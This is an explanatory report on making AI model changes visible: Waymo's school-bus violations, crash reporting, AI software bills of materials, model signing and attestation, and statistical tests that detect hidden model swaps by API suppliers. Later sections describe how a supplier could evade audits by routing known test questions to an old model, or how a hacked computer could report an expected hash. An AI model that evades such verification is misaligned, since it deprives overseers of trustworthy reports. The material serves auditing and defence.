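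Five of Austin's cases came in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because the installation took until November 17, but that can't explain the violation on December 1. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment", a district spokesperson told Community Impact for *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

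Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, puts Austin's total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week gives 23. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the August release, all from before November 15. Several of the others therefore probably had a different cause that the fix did not address.

The violation on January 12 certainly involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo stopped correctly, then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, about whether the vehicle it had detected was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.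 Even a perfect record of software versions would not have revealed the assistant's mistake.

NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA has had far longer to collect incidents since. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it, and the first known case did not lead to one. As of early December, NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

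The public can't check either side's figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential. In Austin's published counts up to mid-January, most violations came before the fix, so NHTSA presumably knows of many incidents that outsiders don't.

### What the public records contain

A bystander can start with recall filings, which are free to read. The school-bus filing is unusually informative because it dates the faulty release and explains the error. But it appeared almost four months after that release and three weeks after Waymo finished repairing the cars. An earlier Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), came six months after the release that replaced the recalled software.

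Waymo didn't have to send the usual letters to owners, because it owned every affected car and had already updated them all. It filed nothing about the more assertive driving style, because it made that change on purpose and was not repairing a defect.

Crash reports are the other main federal source. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and they reported 927 in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 2021, seven crashes have caused serious injuries, in addition to two deaths. One serious-injury crash every eight or nine months is far too few to show whether a particular release made the cars more dangerous. The reports also leave out near misses. None of the violations that Waymo linked to the August release involved a collision,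 so someone reading only crash reports would not have learned of the problem. NHTSA's form asks for the software version, but companies can ask the agency to keep it confidential.

California collects more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, revised its rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report crashes and miles driven under every type of permit, along with system failures and "immobilizations", in which a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. Previously, the DMV learned of these only from social media and the news.

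The new reports would still miss much of what pedestrians notice. Companies must report hard braking only while they are testing, not after they get a permit to carry the public. Even during testing, the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which excludes many streets that people cross on foot. A car that accelerates too soon behind a pedestrian would not appear in the reports unless it hit someone.

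A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The Assembly paper dates this power from January 1, 2026, but the law firm Covington gives July 1 in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice identifies the car, the place and the alleged violation. The Assembly's list of required contents does not include the software version, so someone would have to work out afterwards which release the car was running.

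California's DMV can now also limit a company's hours, area or fleet size, while previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It could therefore order Waymo to stay away at school times, which Austin's school district could only request.

A company must describe its safety case to get a public permit in California, and the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated one for certain changes to how the cars operate. This helps the regulator understand the system, but a safety case is so technical and detailed that few pedestrians would read it.

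European bystanders will get little help from the AI Act's public database of high-risk systems. It is meant for stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, not for AI built into cars or machinery. Its entries will include details such as the provider's name and the system's purpose, which can stay the same however often the model is replaced.

### Lights and radio signals

A car could also display the information itself. Mercedes-Benz has used turquoise lights on some cars to show that the automated driving system is on. They help when someone is behind the wheel, because a pedestrian might otherwise try to make eye contact with a person who isn't driving. They add little on an empty robotaxi. The lights also look the same before and after an update, so people could keep relying on behavior that the update has changed.

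Drones offer a precedent for giving bystanders more specific information. The American Remote ID rule requires most registered drones to broadcast by radio an identifier, their position and speed, and the location of the pilot's controls or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the message. It doesn't include the pilot's name, but the Federal Aviation Administration can look that up in its registration records and share it with the police.

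Drones that broadcast Remote ID show that a small, cheap device can identify itself to strangers. The broadcast reduces pilots' privacy, because an angry neighbour can use the signal to walk up to them. Some pilots object, and one challenged the rule in court as warrantless surveillance, but a federal appeals court upheld it. The signal identifies the drone but not its software, so it would not reveal that its AI model had been replaced.

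A constant unique signal would be worse for a car, because anyone with a few cheap receivers could follow the car around a city. Licence plates already allow tracking, but that takes cameras. Broadcasting only the maker and the software version, which thousands of cars share, would be safer. Even this could single out a car in the first days of a staged release, when only ten cars might have the new version.

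### Three ways to inform the public

Regulators could require a public register of behaviour changes, a machine-readable version code on each device, or advance notice to local authorities.

| | Public register | Version code | Notice to local authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since companies already track their releases | Higher, since devices must send the code and people need a way to read it | Low per notice, but it takes up staff time |
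| Most useful for | Linking a run of incidents to a release | Telling apart two cars that look identical | Warning people who can act on it |
| Main weakness | Few pedestrians would read it | Means little without a register | Fails if nobody passes the warning on |
| Privacy | Little risk | Tracking, if the code is unique | Little risk |

In the Austin case, a register could not have warned anyone that the cars would pass school buses, because Waymo didn't know. But it could have listed a release, in wide use from mid-September, that changed how the cars predict other road users. The district could then have compared that date with its own recordings and asked Waymo about the release in October. A register would probably have helped more with the assertive driving, which Waymo was introducing on purpose. An entry such as "cars now start moving as soon as a pedestrian has cleared their path"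 would have given journalists and schools a specific change to tell people about.

A version code would have been most useful between November 5 and 17, when some cars had the fix and others didn't. If the cameras on the buses had recorded it, the district could have separated failures of the old software from failures of the repair. A web page run by the company would be a cheaper way to get the same result. Anyone could enter a robotaxi's licence plate and a time and get back the software version, without learning where the car was. The answer would be reliable only if the company's records were.

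Local authorities are best placed to use a warning, because they already deal with these cars. In California, autonomous vehicle companies must give first responders a plan for handling their vehicles. They must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The companies could notify the same people when an update changes how the cars behave. For instance, after a power cut in San Francisco left Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo updated how its cars handle such junctions. An officer directing traffic in the next power cut would want to know how the cars will now behave.

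A school district that gets a notice every week will soon stop reading them, so companies should send notices only for changes to how a machine behaves near schools, crossings, emergency vehicles and the like, and put everything else in the register. It makes sense to start with notices and the register, since both are cheap and neither reveals where anyone has been.

### Visitors to a home

A guest in a house with a smart speaker or a robot is in much the same position as a pedestrian. The maker emails the account holder about changes, not the guest. A public register would help little, because few people look up their hosts' appliances before a visit.

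Visitors need to know different things about different devices. With a speaker, they mainly need to know what it picks up and what it does with the recording, and an update can change both. With a robot, they need to know how it moves. A babysitter who comes every Friday may have learned that the robot stops whenever a child runs past. If a new model makes it slow down and steer around the child instead, the babysitter could still be counting on it to stop. The parents may have installed the update on Tuesday and forgotten about it.

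The host is the obvious person to tell guests about a change, but can do so only if the maker's notice describes it. Spoken announcements would reach guests as well as the household. It would be better for the robot to repeat the announcement to everyone for the first two weeks than to tell only the people who haven't heard it. Otherwise it would have to recognise and remember visitors, which many guests would like even less than being surprised by the change. The robot could also carry a printed code that opens a page listing recent changes. Guests should be able to mute a speaker or stop a robot with a clearly marked button, without the owner's app.

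## What can a bill of materials tell us about a model?

A guest can use a code printed on a robot to find a version number, but the number means little unless someone has recorded what that version contains. Software companies increasingly record this in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An SBOM can show that a model has changed, and sometimes what its developer built it from, but it shows much less about how the device will behave.

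An entry for one component of a household robot might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Northlight Vision |
| Name | camera-reader |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Hash | 9f2c…41a7 |
| Dependency | Included in robot software 5.1 |

The hash lets anyone who has the file check that it is the one on the list. The dependency line shows where the component sits in the larger product. A full SBOM can contain hundreds of such entries, because components have components of their own.

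Companies use SBOMs mainly for security. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in camera-reader 2.3.1, the robot's maker can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that version, without opening up any robots.

### Adding the model

An ordinary entry in a software bill of materials (SBOM) can identify a model's file, but it has no place for the model's origins or test results. The two most common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have extensions for recording them.

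The SPDX AI profile, introduced in 2024, describes a model as a software package with extra fields for its type, training, known limitations and test results. It can link the model to the datasets its developer used and to the older model it descends from. Another field records whether the system can act without a human.

CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and attaches a model card, a structured summary of its design, training and results. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AI SBOMs automatically, puts the training techniques in the model card and lists each training dataset as a separate component of type "data".

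A CycloneDX model card can also list results separately for different groups of test cases. A robot maker could give one success rate for empty rooms and another for rooms with children in them, so a decline in the second would be visible even if the average improved. This breakdown is probably the most useful thing an SBOM could contain for someone who lives with the robot, but it is optional, like the other AI fields in both formats.

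### What governments ask for

The US government published its first list of minimum elements for SBOMs in July 2021. It included the supplier, name and version of each component, but no hash. If a supplier replaced a file and kept the version number, the SBOMs from before and after the change could be identical apart from their dates.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* closes that gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 partner agencies and published it on July 29, 2026. Each component should now have a hash, and each new software version should have its own SBOM. The SBOM should also list the components inside a product's direct components. These recommendations are not legally binding.

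The 2026 document adds no fields for AI, and it allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a maker could argue that they don't belong on the list. But CISA probably did not intend this, because it also counts AI systems among the components of software.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries had already produced a separate list for AI. They outlined the idea in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the details followed in May 2026, in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026). For each model, the list includes:

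- its name, version and producer
- the date of its last update
- a hash of the weights or model file
- its lineage, such as the model its developer fine-tuned to make it
- its known weaknesses and limitations

Ten more fields describe each dataset, including where the data came from and how the developer processed it.

The G7 list also includes "key performance indicators" such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and delay, but none of them would show how often a robot drops a plate or a car brakes for no reason. A maker can link to a model card with such results, but doesn't have to. The agencies also considered a field for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. That seems a pity in the case of robots, because a wrong movement does more harm than a wrong answer from a model that only gives advice.

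The G7 list is voluntary too, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that it will probably change as AI develops. CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* quotes three specialists who welcomed it but had reservations. Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, thought "minimum elements" was the wrong name for a list of things a company might include. Daniel Bardenstein wondered how easily organisations could put it into practice. Dmitry Raidman thought it covered 80 to 90% of what is needed but didn't deal adequately with what happens while the system runs. Bardenstein and Raidman have both built tools that generate AI SBOMs, so they would benefit if more companies had to produce them.

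The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a software bill of materials for connected products from December 11, 2027. The list must be in a common machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A robot's top-level dependency might be a navigation package, with the neural network one level down, so the maker could list the package, leave out the network and still comply.

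The CRA may not even require a model to be on the list. The act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", a definition that fits model weights less well than the one in UN R156. The European Commission has the power to specify what an SBOM must contain, and it could remove the doubt by requiring model files to be listed.

Many devices will be exempt from the duty for years. According to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on product safety, products that reach the market before December 11, 2027 fall under the CRA only if someone substantially modifies them. An ordinary model swap often won't count as a substantial modification, so a robot bought next year could receive several new models without its maker ever having to produce an SBOM.

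The CRA doesn't apply to cars. In the United States, the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 aims to keep out technology from companies linked to China or Russia. It covers the software for automated driving and for a car's outside connections, starting with model year 2027. The department proposed that carmakers submit SBOMs but dropped this from the final rule. Companies instead declare that they comply and keep records of how they checked, which can include an SBOM. The rule is about who made the software, so a carmaker that replaced one American driving model with another would have no reason under it to report how the new one drives.

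### A robot before and after a swap

Suppose the maker of a home robot installs a new movement model over the air in June. It keeps an SBOM for each software version and fills in the AI fields honestly. The relevant lines might look like this, again with invented details:

| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 3 | June 9 |
| Movement model | HomeMove 3.0 | HomeMove 3.1 |
| Hash of its weights | 70d4…e92b | c518…06fa |
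| Base model | OpenReach 2 | OpenReach 4 |
| Training data | 40,000 hours in homes | The same, plus 25,000 hours in warehouses |
| Chores finished in tests | 94% | 96% |
| Known limitations | Transparent objects | Transparent objects |
| Emergency-stop software | StopArm 2.4, hash 1be0…77c3 | StopArm 2.4, hash 1be0…77c3 |
| Speech model | TalkPoint cloud service, hash unknown | TalkPoint cloud service, hash unknown |

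The comparison shows that between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the movement model, the maker changed the base model and added a lot of training data from warehouses, where there are no toddlers. This is a bigger change than you would expect from the version numbers, and it would give an investigator good reason to test the robot around children again. The emergency-stop software is the same file as before, so a change in that file can't explain any new problem.

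If owners began reporting in mid-June that the robot was bumping into people, these two lists would give the investigator a date to compare with the complaints and a specific change to test.

But the table doesn't show how close the arm now passes to people. The success rate could also have risen even though the new model fails at some tasks the old one got right (negative flips). The line on limitations is unchanged, either because the new model has no new weaknesses or because nobody has found any yet.

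The line for the speech model is also unchanged, though the supplier could have replaced the model several times between March and June.

An SBOM may omit settings and instructions. If the maker had shortened the distance at which the robot slows down for people, the change would probably be in a configuration file, which CISA allows in an SBOM but doesn't require. The G7 list has no field for system instructions, so a maker could rewrite them and issue a new SBOM that matched the old one except for its date.

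An SBOM describes a software version rather than an individual machine, so the investigator also needs to know which SBOM applies to which robot, especially during a staged release.

### What a hash can and can't show

A hash changes completely if a developer alters one weight out of several billion, or just saves the same weights in a different file format. Nobody can tell from comparing the old and new hashes whether the change is unnoticeable or makes the robot dangerous.

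An unchanged hash is stronger evidence, because it is practically impossible for two different files to share one by accident. But the same model can behave differently when the software around it changes, as happened with Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3.

A device maker that rents a model on a supplier's server usually has no file to hash. In such cases, both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tell whoever writes the SBOM to mark the hash as unknown. That is honest, but the reader learns little more than the name of a service.

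European law may not fill the gap, because a standard model rented from a supplier arguably isn't part of the device under the CRA. According to a summary by Sorena, a compliance company, the Commission's draft guidance would have manufacturers treat standard services like this much as they treat outside components, by assessing the risks and taking precautions. So a toy company might have to assess the risks of renting a language model, but the model's supplier would have no duty under the CRA to give the company an SBOM.

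The toy company could ask for an SBOM in its contract. A supplier that updates its service several times a day could hardly send a new one each time, and CISA warns that so many SBOMs might overwhelm both sides. It suggests letting customers retrieve a snapshot automatically when they need one. For a talking toy, the supplier might only need to send a notice and a new SBOM whenever it replaces the model, and keep a dated log of smaller changes.

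### Who checks the list?

An SBOM is the author's own account of a product. A digital signature can show who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have left something out or got it wrong. A signature on software has the same limits. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets robots refuse unsigned or altered packages, but the paper explicitly excludes the case of a trusted publisher who uploads harmful code.

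CISA's minimum elements don't cover how to confirm that an SBOM is accurate and complete, but CISA mentions tools that analyse the finished software and look for components missing from the list. If the maker hasn't locked a robot's memory, an inspector could copy the model's weights from it, calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the SBOM.

The hash is the easiest entry to verify, but it is one of the least informative about the model's behaviour. The training data is much harder to check. Nobody can read a full list of datasets out of a model's weights, so an inspector would need the developer's records.

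There is little evidence on how complete the SBOMs of robots, cars and speakers are, partly because most makers don't publish them. For ordinary software, researchers have repeatedly found that different SBOM generators produce different lists for the same program. The 2021 guidance called for recipients to tolerate mistakes. In the new version, CISA says tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data, but it gives no measurements.

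Lists of AI components are probably less complete than lists of ordinary software components. Many tools that generate these lists read the records that programming tools keep of installed packages, so they can miss a model that somebody copied into a folder as a large file. They can't find the base model or the training data this way either, so a person has to enter them.

CISA now recommends that SBOM authors state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, which would at least help readers interpret the gaps. A robot's SBOM that lists the base model as "unknown" would be worrying, because the company would be selling a machine without knowing where the model that controls it came from. "Withheld" might only mean that the company doesn't want to help its competitors.

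### Should the public be able to read it?

The CRA gives owners no right to see an SBOM. The act's preamble says that these lists can help users track vulnerabilities, but that manufacturers should not have to publish them. A manufacturer that chooses to share its SBOM with users must tell them where to find it.

Authorities can get a product's SBOM if they give reasons and need it to check the product's cybersecurity. They can also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how much Europe depends on particular software, but only anonymised totals may go into the EU-wide assessment. A safety problem is not by itself a reason to demand an SBOM under the CRA, so an authority investigating why a robot had started hitting people would have to rely on other laws.

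Makers have understandable reasons for keeping the lists confidential. An attacker who learns that a speaker contains an outdated component knows which weakness to try. Competitors would like to copy the choice of base model and training data, which can take years of expensive experiments. A supplier's contract may also forbid the device maker to name the supplier. A less sympathetic reason is that some companies presumably worry that a list of datasets would invite copyright claims.

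The security argument for secrecy is weaker than it looks for software inside a device, because a capable attacker can buy the device and take it apart. Owners and small repair shops usually can't examine the software this way, so secrecy may hinder them more than it hinders attackers. The argument is stronger for software on a server, which outsiders can't examine in the same way.

The commercial argument against disclosure is better, but it applies to only some of the fields. A competitor can't reconstruct a model from its hash. Anyone can calculate the hash of a public file, so the hash could reveal that a company uses an openly published model unchanged. Even light retraining, though, would produce a different hash. A version number and the date of the last model change would reveal even less.

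Splitting the list therefore makes sense. Makers could publish the model's version, date, hash and known limitations, and show the base model, suppliers and training data only to authorities and accident investigators. CISA accepts such access controls as long as people who are authorised to have the data can still get it. Known limitations should be public, even though companies may be reluctant to list them, because a driver or a babysitter can act on that information.

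## Can anyone prove which model a device is running?

If the model is stored on the device, the device maker can use well-established cryptography to prove which model is running. If the model runs on a server, the device maker needs evidence from the supplier's hardware, which the supplier must agree to provide. Everyone else can only send the model questions and study the answers, which often reveals a swap but can't prove that none happened.

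### One model file, five checks

Suppose a carmaker has retrained the network that finds lane markings and wants to be able to show which network a particular car was using on the day of a crash. The new weights are in a file, here called lanes-8. Five checks can be used to trace that file from the carmaker's computers to an investigator.

After testing, the carmaker calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the carmaker approved exactly this file. A model usually consists of several files, including its settings, so the model-signing format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, uses a single signature for a list of all the files' hashes. Checking the signature reveals whether a hacker has altered the weights on the release server or a file was damaged in copying. It doesn't help if the team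 signs the wrong version or a thief steals the key.

The device also needs a rule for whose signatures to accept. In Qin and colleagues' system for robot software packages, the robot first checks that the signature matches the file, then looks for the signer on its operator's own list of trusted publishers. A hospital and a warehouse can therefore use the same download site but trust different companies. The researchers simulated 4,000 attacks with unknown publishers, altered files, forged signatures and publishers the operator no longer trusted, and the system refused every package. However, it accepted 34 of 1,000 genuine but outdated packages because it misread unusual version numbers.

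An outdated file's signature remains valid, so an attacker who knows a weakness in lanes-7 could send the car the real lanes-7. Uptane, a security framework for delivering car software, guards against this and against break-ins at the carmaker. One server, the image repository, holds the approved files, and another, the director, selects which file each car gets. The car installs lanes-8 only if signed lists from both servers agree, so a hacker who controls only the director can't make the car install a file of their own. The lists also carry version numbers and expiry dates, so the car can reject old lists.

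*zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which, after an update, each computer in the car signs a report containing the hash of its software. The main computer bundles the reports and sends them to the carmaker. The carmaker then has a record of what each computer reported, but a hacked computer could report the hash the carmaker expects.

The carmaker also controls both servers, so it could sign a special version for a few cars, or later claim that lanes-8 came out in June when it came out in April. An append-only public log makes both much harder. The carmaker submits the file's hash and version number, and the log adds the date. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. If someone deletes or backdates an entry, that final hash no longer matches the copies outsiders have saved. Checking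 that lanes-8 is in a log with a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, uses a log of this kind. A log protects car owners only if the car rejects files that aren't in the log. Otherwise, the company could leave a release out. Somebody also has to read the log to notice strange entries.

Next comes the moment when the car loads the file. A mechanic or a hacker could have replaced lanes-8 after installation, or the update could have reported success and left the old network active. With measured boot, each piece of software calculates the hash of the next one before starting it, and a security chip mixes that hash into a stored value:

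new value = hash(old value + hash of the next piece)

The chip allows no other change to the value until the car restarts, so a tampered program can't remove the evidence after it loads. This helps with lanes-8 only if the carmaker includes the weights in the measurements. Measured boot traditionally covers firmware and the operating system, but a driving program may load its network later. A measurement at start-up would also miss changes made to the weights in memory while the car is running.

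Finally, the evidence has to leave the car in a form that nobody can fake, which is the purpose of remote attestation. RFC 9334, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, divides this work into roles. The car, as the attester, produces the evidence. A verifier checks it, and a relying party, such as a regulator, acts on the result. An endorser, often the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the chip's signing key. A reference value provider supplies the hashes that a genuine car should have.

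The verifier sends the car a random number, and the chip signs that number together with its stored value. The random number prevents a hacked car from resending last month's evidence. The verifier then compares the stored value with the one it expects for lanes-8. If the carmaker runs the verifier and also supplies the expected values, the regulator still has to take the company's word. The regulator would do better to run its own verifier and get the hash from the public log.

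Attestation shows what the car has loaded now, which may not be what it had loaded on the day of the crash. To prove what was loaded then, the carmaker, or preferably someone more independent, would have to collect evidence regularly and keep it. A copy saved each time the car starts would take little space and settle most disputes about which model was loaded on a given date.

### A shorter proof for cars

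Uptane's reports grow with the number of computers in a car. For a car with 100 computers, Tangade and colleagues measured a 98.6-kilobyte bundle that took 15.47 seconds to verify. Their alternative, zk-ScalHard, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one computer prove a statement to another without revealing the data behind it.

The design divides the 100 computers into four zones of 25. Each computer sends an authentication code to its zone's controller, which produces a proof that all 25 codes match the expected state. The car's central computer combines the four proofs into one and sends it to the carmaker. The secrets used in the proofs come from tiny manufacturing differences in the chips. A chip can recreate its secret when needed, so the secret is in memory only for the 4.2 seconds or so it takes to make a proof and is never kept in permanent storage.

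The final proof is 809 bytes long and takes 2.1 seconds to verify, however many computers the car has. In the researchers' tests, this was faster than Uptane for cars with 14 or more computers.

These figures come from a laptop simulation, and the researchers still plan to test the design on car hardware. The savings may also matter less than they seem to. A car about to download a large neural network can easily send 98.6 kilobytes. The 15.47 seconds for 100 reports is about 0.15 seconds each, while Qin and colleagues checked one signature in about 30 millionths of a second on their own laptop. The computers and methods differ, but a gap of about 5,000 times suggests that much of the delay comes from Uptane's demonstration code rather than from checking signatures.

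The part of the design that combines the four proofs uses only 518 constraints, the basic equations that make up such a proof. Fully checking even one proof of this type inside another normally takes thousands. The published version may therefore leave some of the checking to ordinary software on the central computer, and a hacker could alter that software.

With zk-ScalHard, the carmaker's server can check only whether the car's state is valid. This keeps the list of software versions from hackers, but it can also keep an investigator from finding out which model was steering. During a staged release, for example, lanes-7 and lanes-8 could both be valid, and the check wouldn't distinguish between them.

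### Models on servers

The checks inside a car or speaker don't cover a model in a data centre, but the data centre can run similar ones. Some processors can encrypt the memory they work in, which makes it hard even for the supplier's staff to interfere. They can also sign a measurement of the software and weights they have loaded. The device maker verifies the measurement and sends requests only if it is right.

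*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on auditing hosted language models, concludes that such hardware offers the most robust protection against a supplier that swaps models in software. This protection works only if the device maker knows which hashes to expect for the weights and the program that runs them. The supplier would have to publish those hashes, but not the weights themselves. Ideally, it would also publish the program's source code so that outsiders could check what the program does.

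A toy company like FoloToy could use this to have its server hold back a child's question until the supplier's hardware showed that it was running the model the company had tested. If the supplier swapped the model unannounced, the toy would stop talking. That would annoy families, but the company would find out about the new model before any child talked to it.

The evidence must also cover each answer, because otherwise a supplier could show the device maker one properly configured machine and send most requests to a cheaper one. With a router like the one in Alexa+, every model that might handle a request would need its own evidence. The measurement would also have to include the system instructions.

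*IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes an auditing system for hosted models, describes secure hardware and cryptographic proofs as two routes to the same goal. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without requiring anyone to trust a chip. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is too slow to prove each answer before a speaker gives it or a robot arm acts on it. It might still be practical to demand proofs afterwards for a small random sample of answers, without the supplier knowing in advance which ones will be checked.

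### Testing from outside

Without the supplier's cooperation, the remaining option is to compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They collected one set of answers from a commercial service and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same questions. Language models vary their wording, so even two sets from the same model won't match exactly. The test therefore measures whether answers from different sets differ more than answers within a set:

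distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same character. The distance between two sets of answers is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If all three averages are 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the average between the sets is only 9 and the other two are still 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least that far apart.

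In simulations with about 250 answers per set, the test typically detected 77.4% of changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company. All supposedly served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

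These differences don't prove that anyone cheated, since a company might have compressed the weights to save money or set up the software slightly wrong. But some services differed from the original as much as an entirely different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and its endpoints passed every test. The researchers say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

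A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined unofficial resellers that offer well-known models without the makers' regional restrictions. Of 24 endpoints, 11 did not match the model they advertised. One advertised as GPT-5 gave answers that looked more like those of a small open model. The device makers discussed here mostly contract directly with their suppliers, so such swaps are probably much rarer among them.

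Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of the swaps and raised false alarms about 4.67% of the time. A fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, missed 5% of the swaps.

To detect changes over time, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. Even light retraining shifts those probabilities slightly. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those that replied, Nebius AI, added that it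 makes changes regularly.

This monitoring costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint. But fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the necessary probabilities. The method also can't tell a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 changes may not have been model swaps.

A supplier can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this. The test first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings between companies. It then scores each answer by how much more surprising it is than the claimed model's own answers would be, and counts the answers that are more than three standard deviations too surprising.

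When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, *API-TAIL* detected this with 200 requests between 33% and 100% of the time across the four main comparisons. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, never detected it in the comparisons where the company tried them. But in one setting, *API-TAIL* almost always missed an older release of the same model served by the developer's own platform, even when that release answered 25% of requests.

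*KBF* (2026) reports better results from using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. The method detected all 155 swaps tested across 16 commercial models and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. The tester needs access to the official service for comparison, which works for checking a reseller. If the official supplier changes the model, however, both sides of the comparison change, and the tester would need answers saved from before the change.

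A device maker could run several of these tests on its supplier, but a speaker's owner would find it much harder without the model's probabilities or a trusted copy to compare with. If Alexa+ sends a tenth of its requests to another model to save time, this honest routing also resembles the cheating that *API-TAIL* is meant to detect. These methods compare text, so they would need considerable changes to detect a swap from the way a robot moves its arm.

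Outside tests do have one advantage over hashes: they can detect changes that don't alter the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new system instructions among the changes a hosted model can undergo.

### Why two models gave the same 24 answers

Two leading models answered the 24-question test mentioned earlier identically, but the test's design suggests this does not mean outside testing is hopeless. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Governed Individuation* that the questions were multiple choice and covered topics such as planning a task, judging what an object can be used for and refusing unsafe requests. The sensible answer was always option A. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each took the test three times and chose A every time. Adding an instruction that pressed the models to be efficient changed none of their answers.

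The test used only questions that a competent model gets right, and correct answers look the same from any model. Even a program that printed "A" 24 times would have passed as either model. Tests that examine wording do much better. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, Model Equality Testing distinguished nearly all pairs among 13 models every time and had trouble only with closely related Llama models.

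Qin and colleagues are still right about the broader point that a fixed set of questions can verify only a model's answers to those questions. Suppose a robot's new model acts differently from the old one in 1% of situations. Even if the 24 questions were a random sample of those situations, the chance that all of them would miss the difference is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 300 random questions, and repeating the same 24 every week wouldn't improve the odds.

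A supplier can also easily cheat a fixed set of questions by recognising them and sending them to the old model while sending everything else to the new one. Changing the questions regularly and hiding them among ordinary requests would make this harder.

A test that is good at identifying a model can reveal little about whether the model is safe. Two good models are often easiest to tell apart by harmless differences, such as how they describe a kitchen. A different description may reveal a swap, but it doesn't show whether the robot will now move too close to a child. Finding that out requires testing the robot near a child-sized dummy.

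### Identifying a robot by its permissions

Qin and colleagues would identify a robot by hashing a signed statement of what it is for, what it may and may not do, which body it may control and who may update it. They think the weights are the wrong thing to identify because a robot that learns on the job changes them all the time, so a hash of them goes out of date with the first adjustment.

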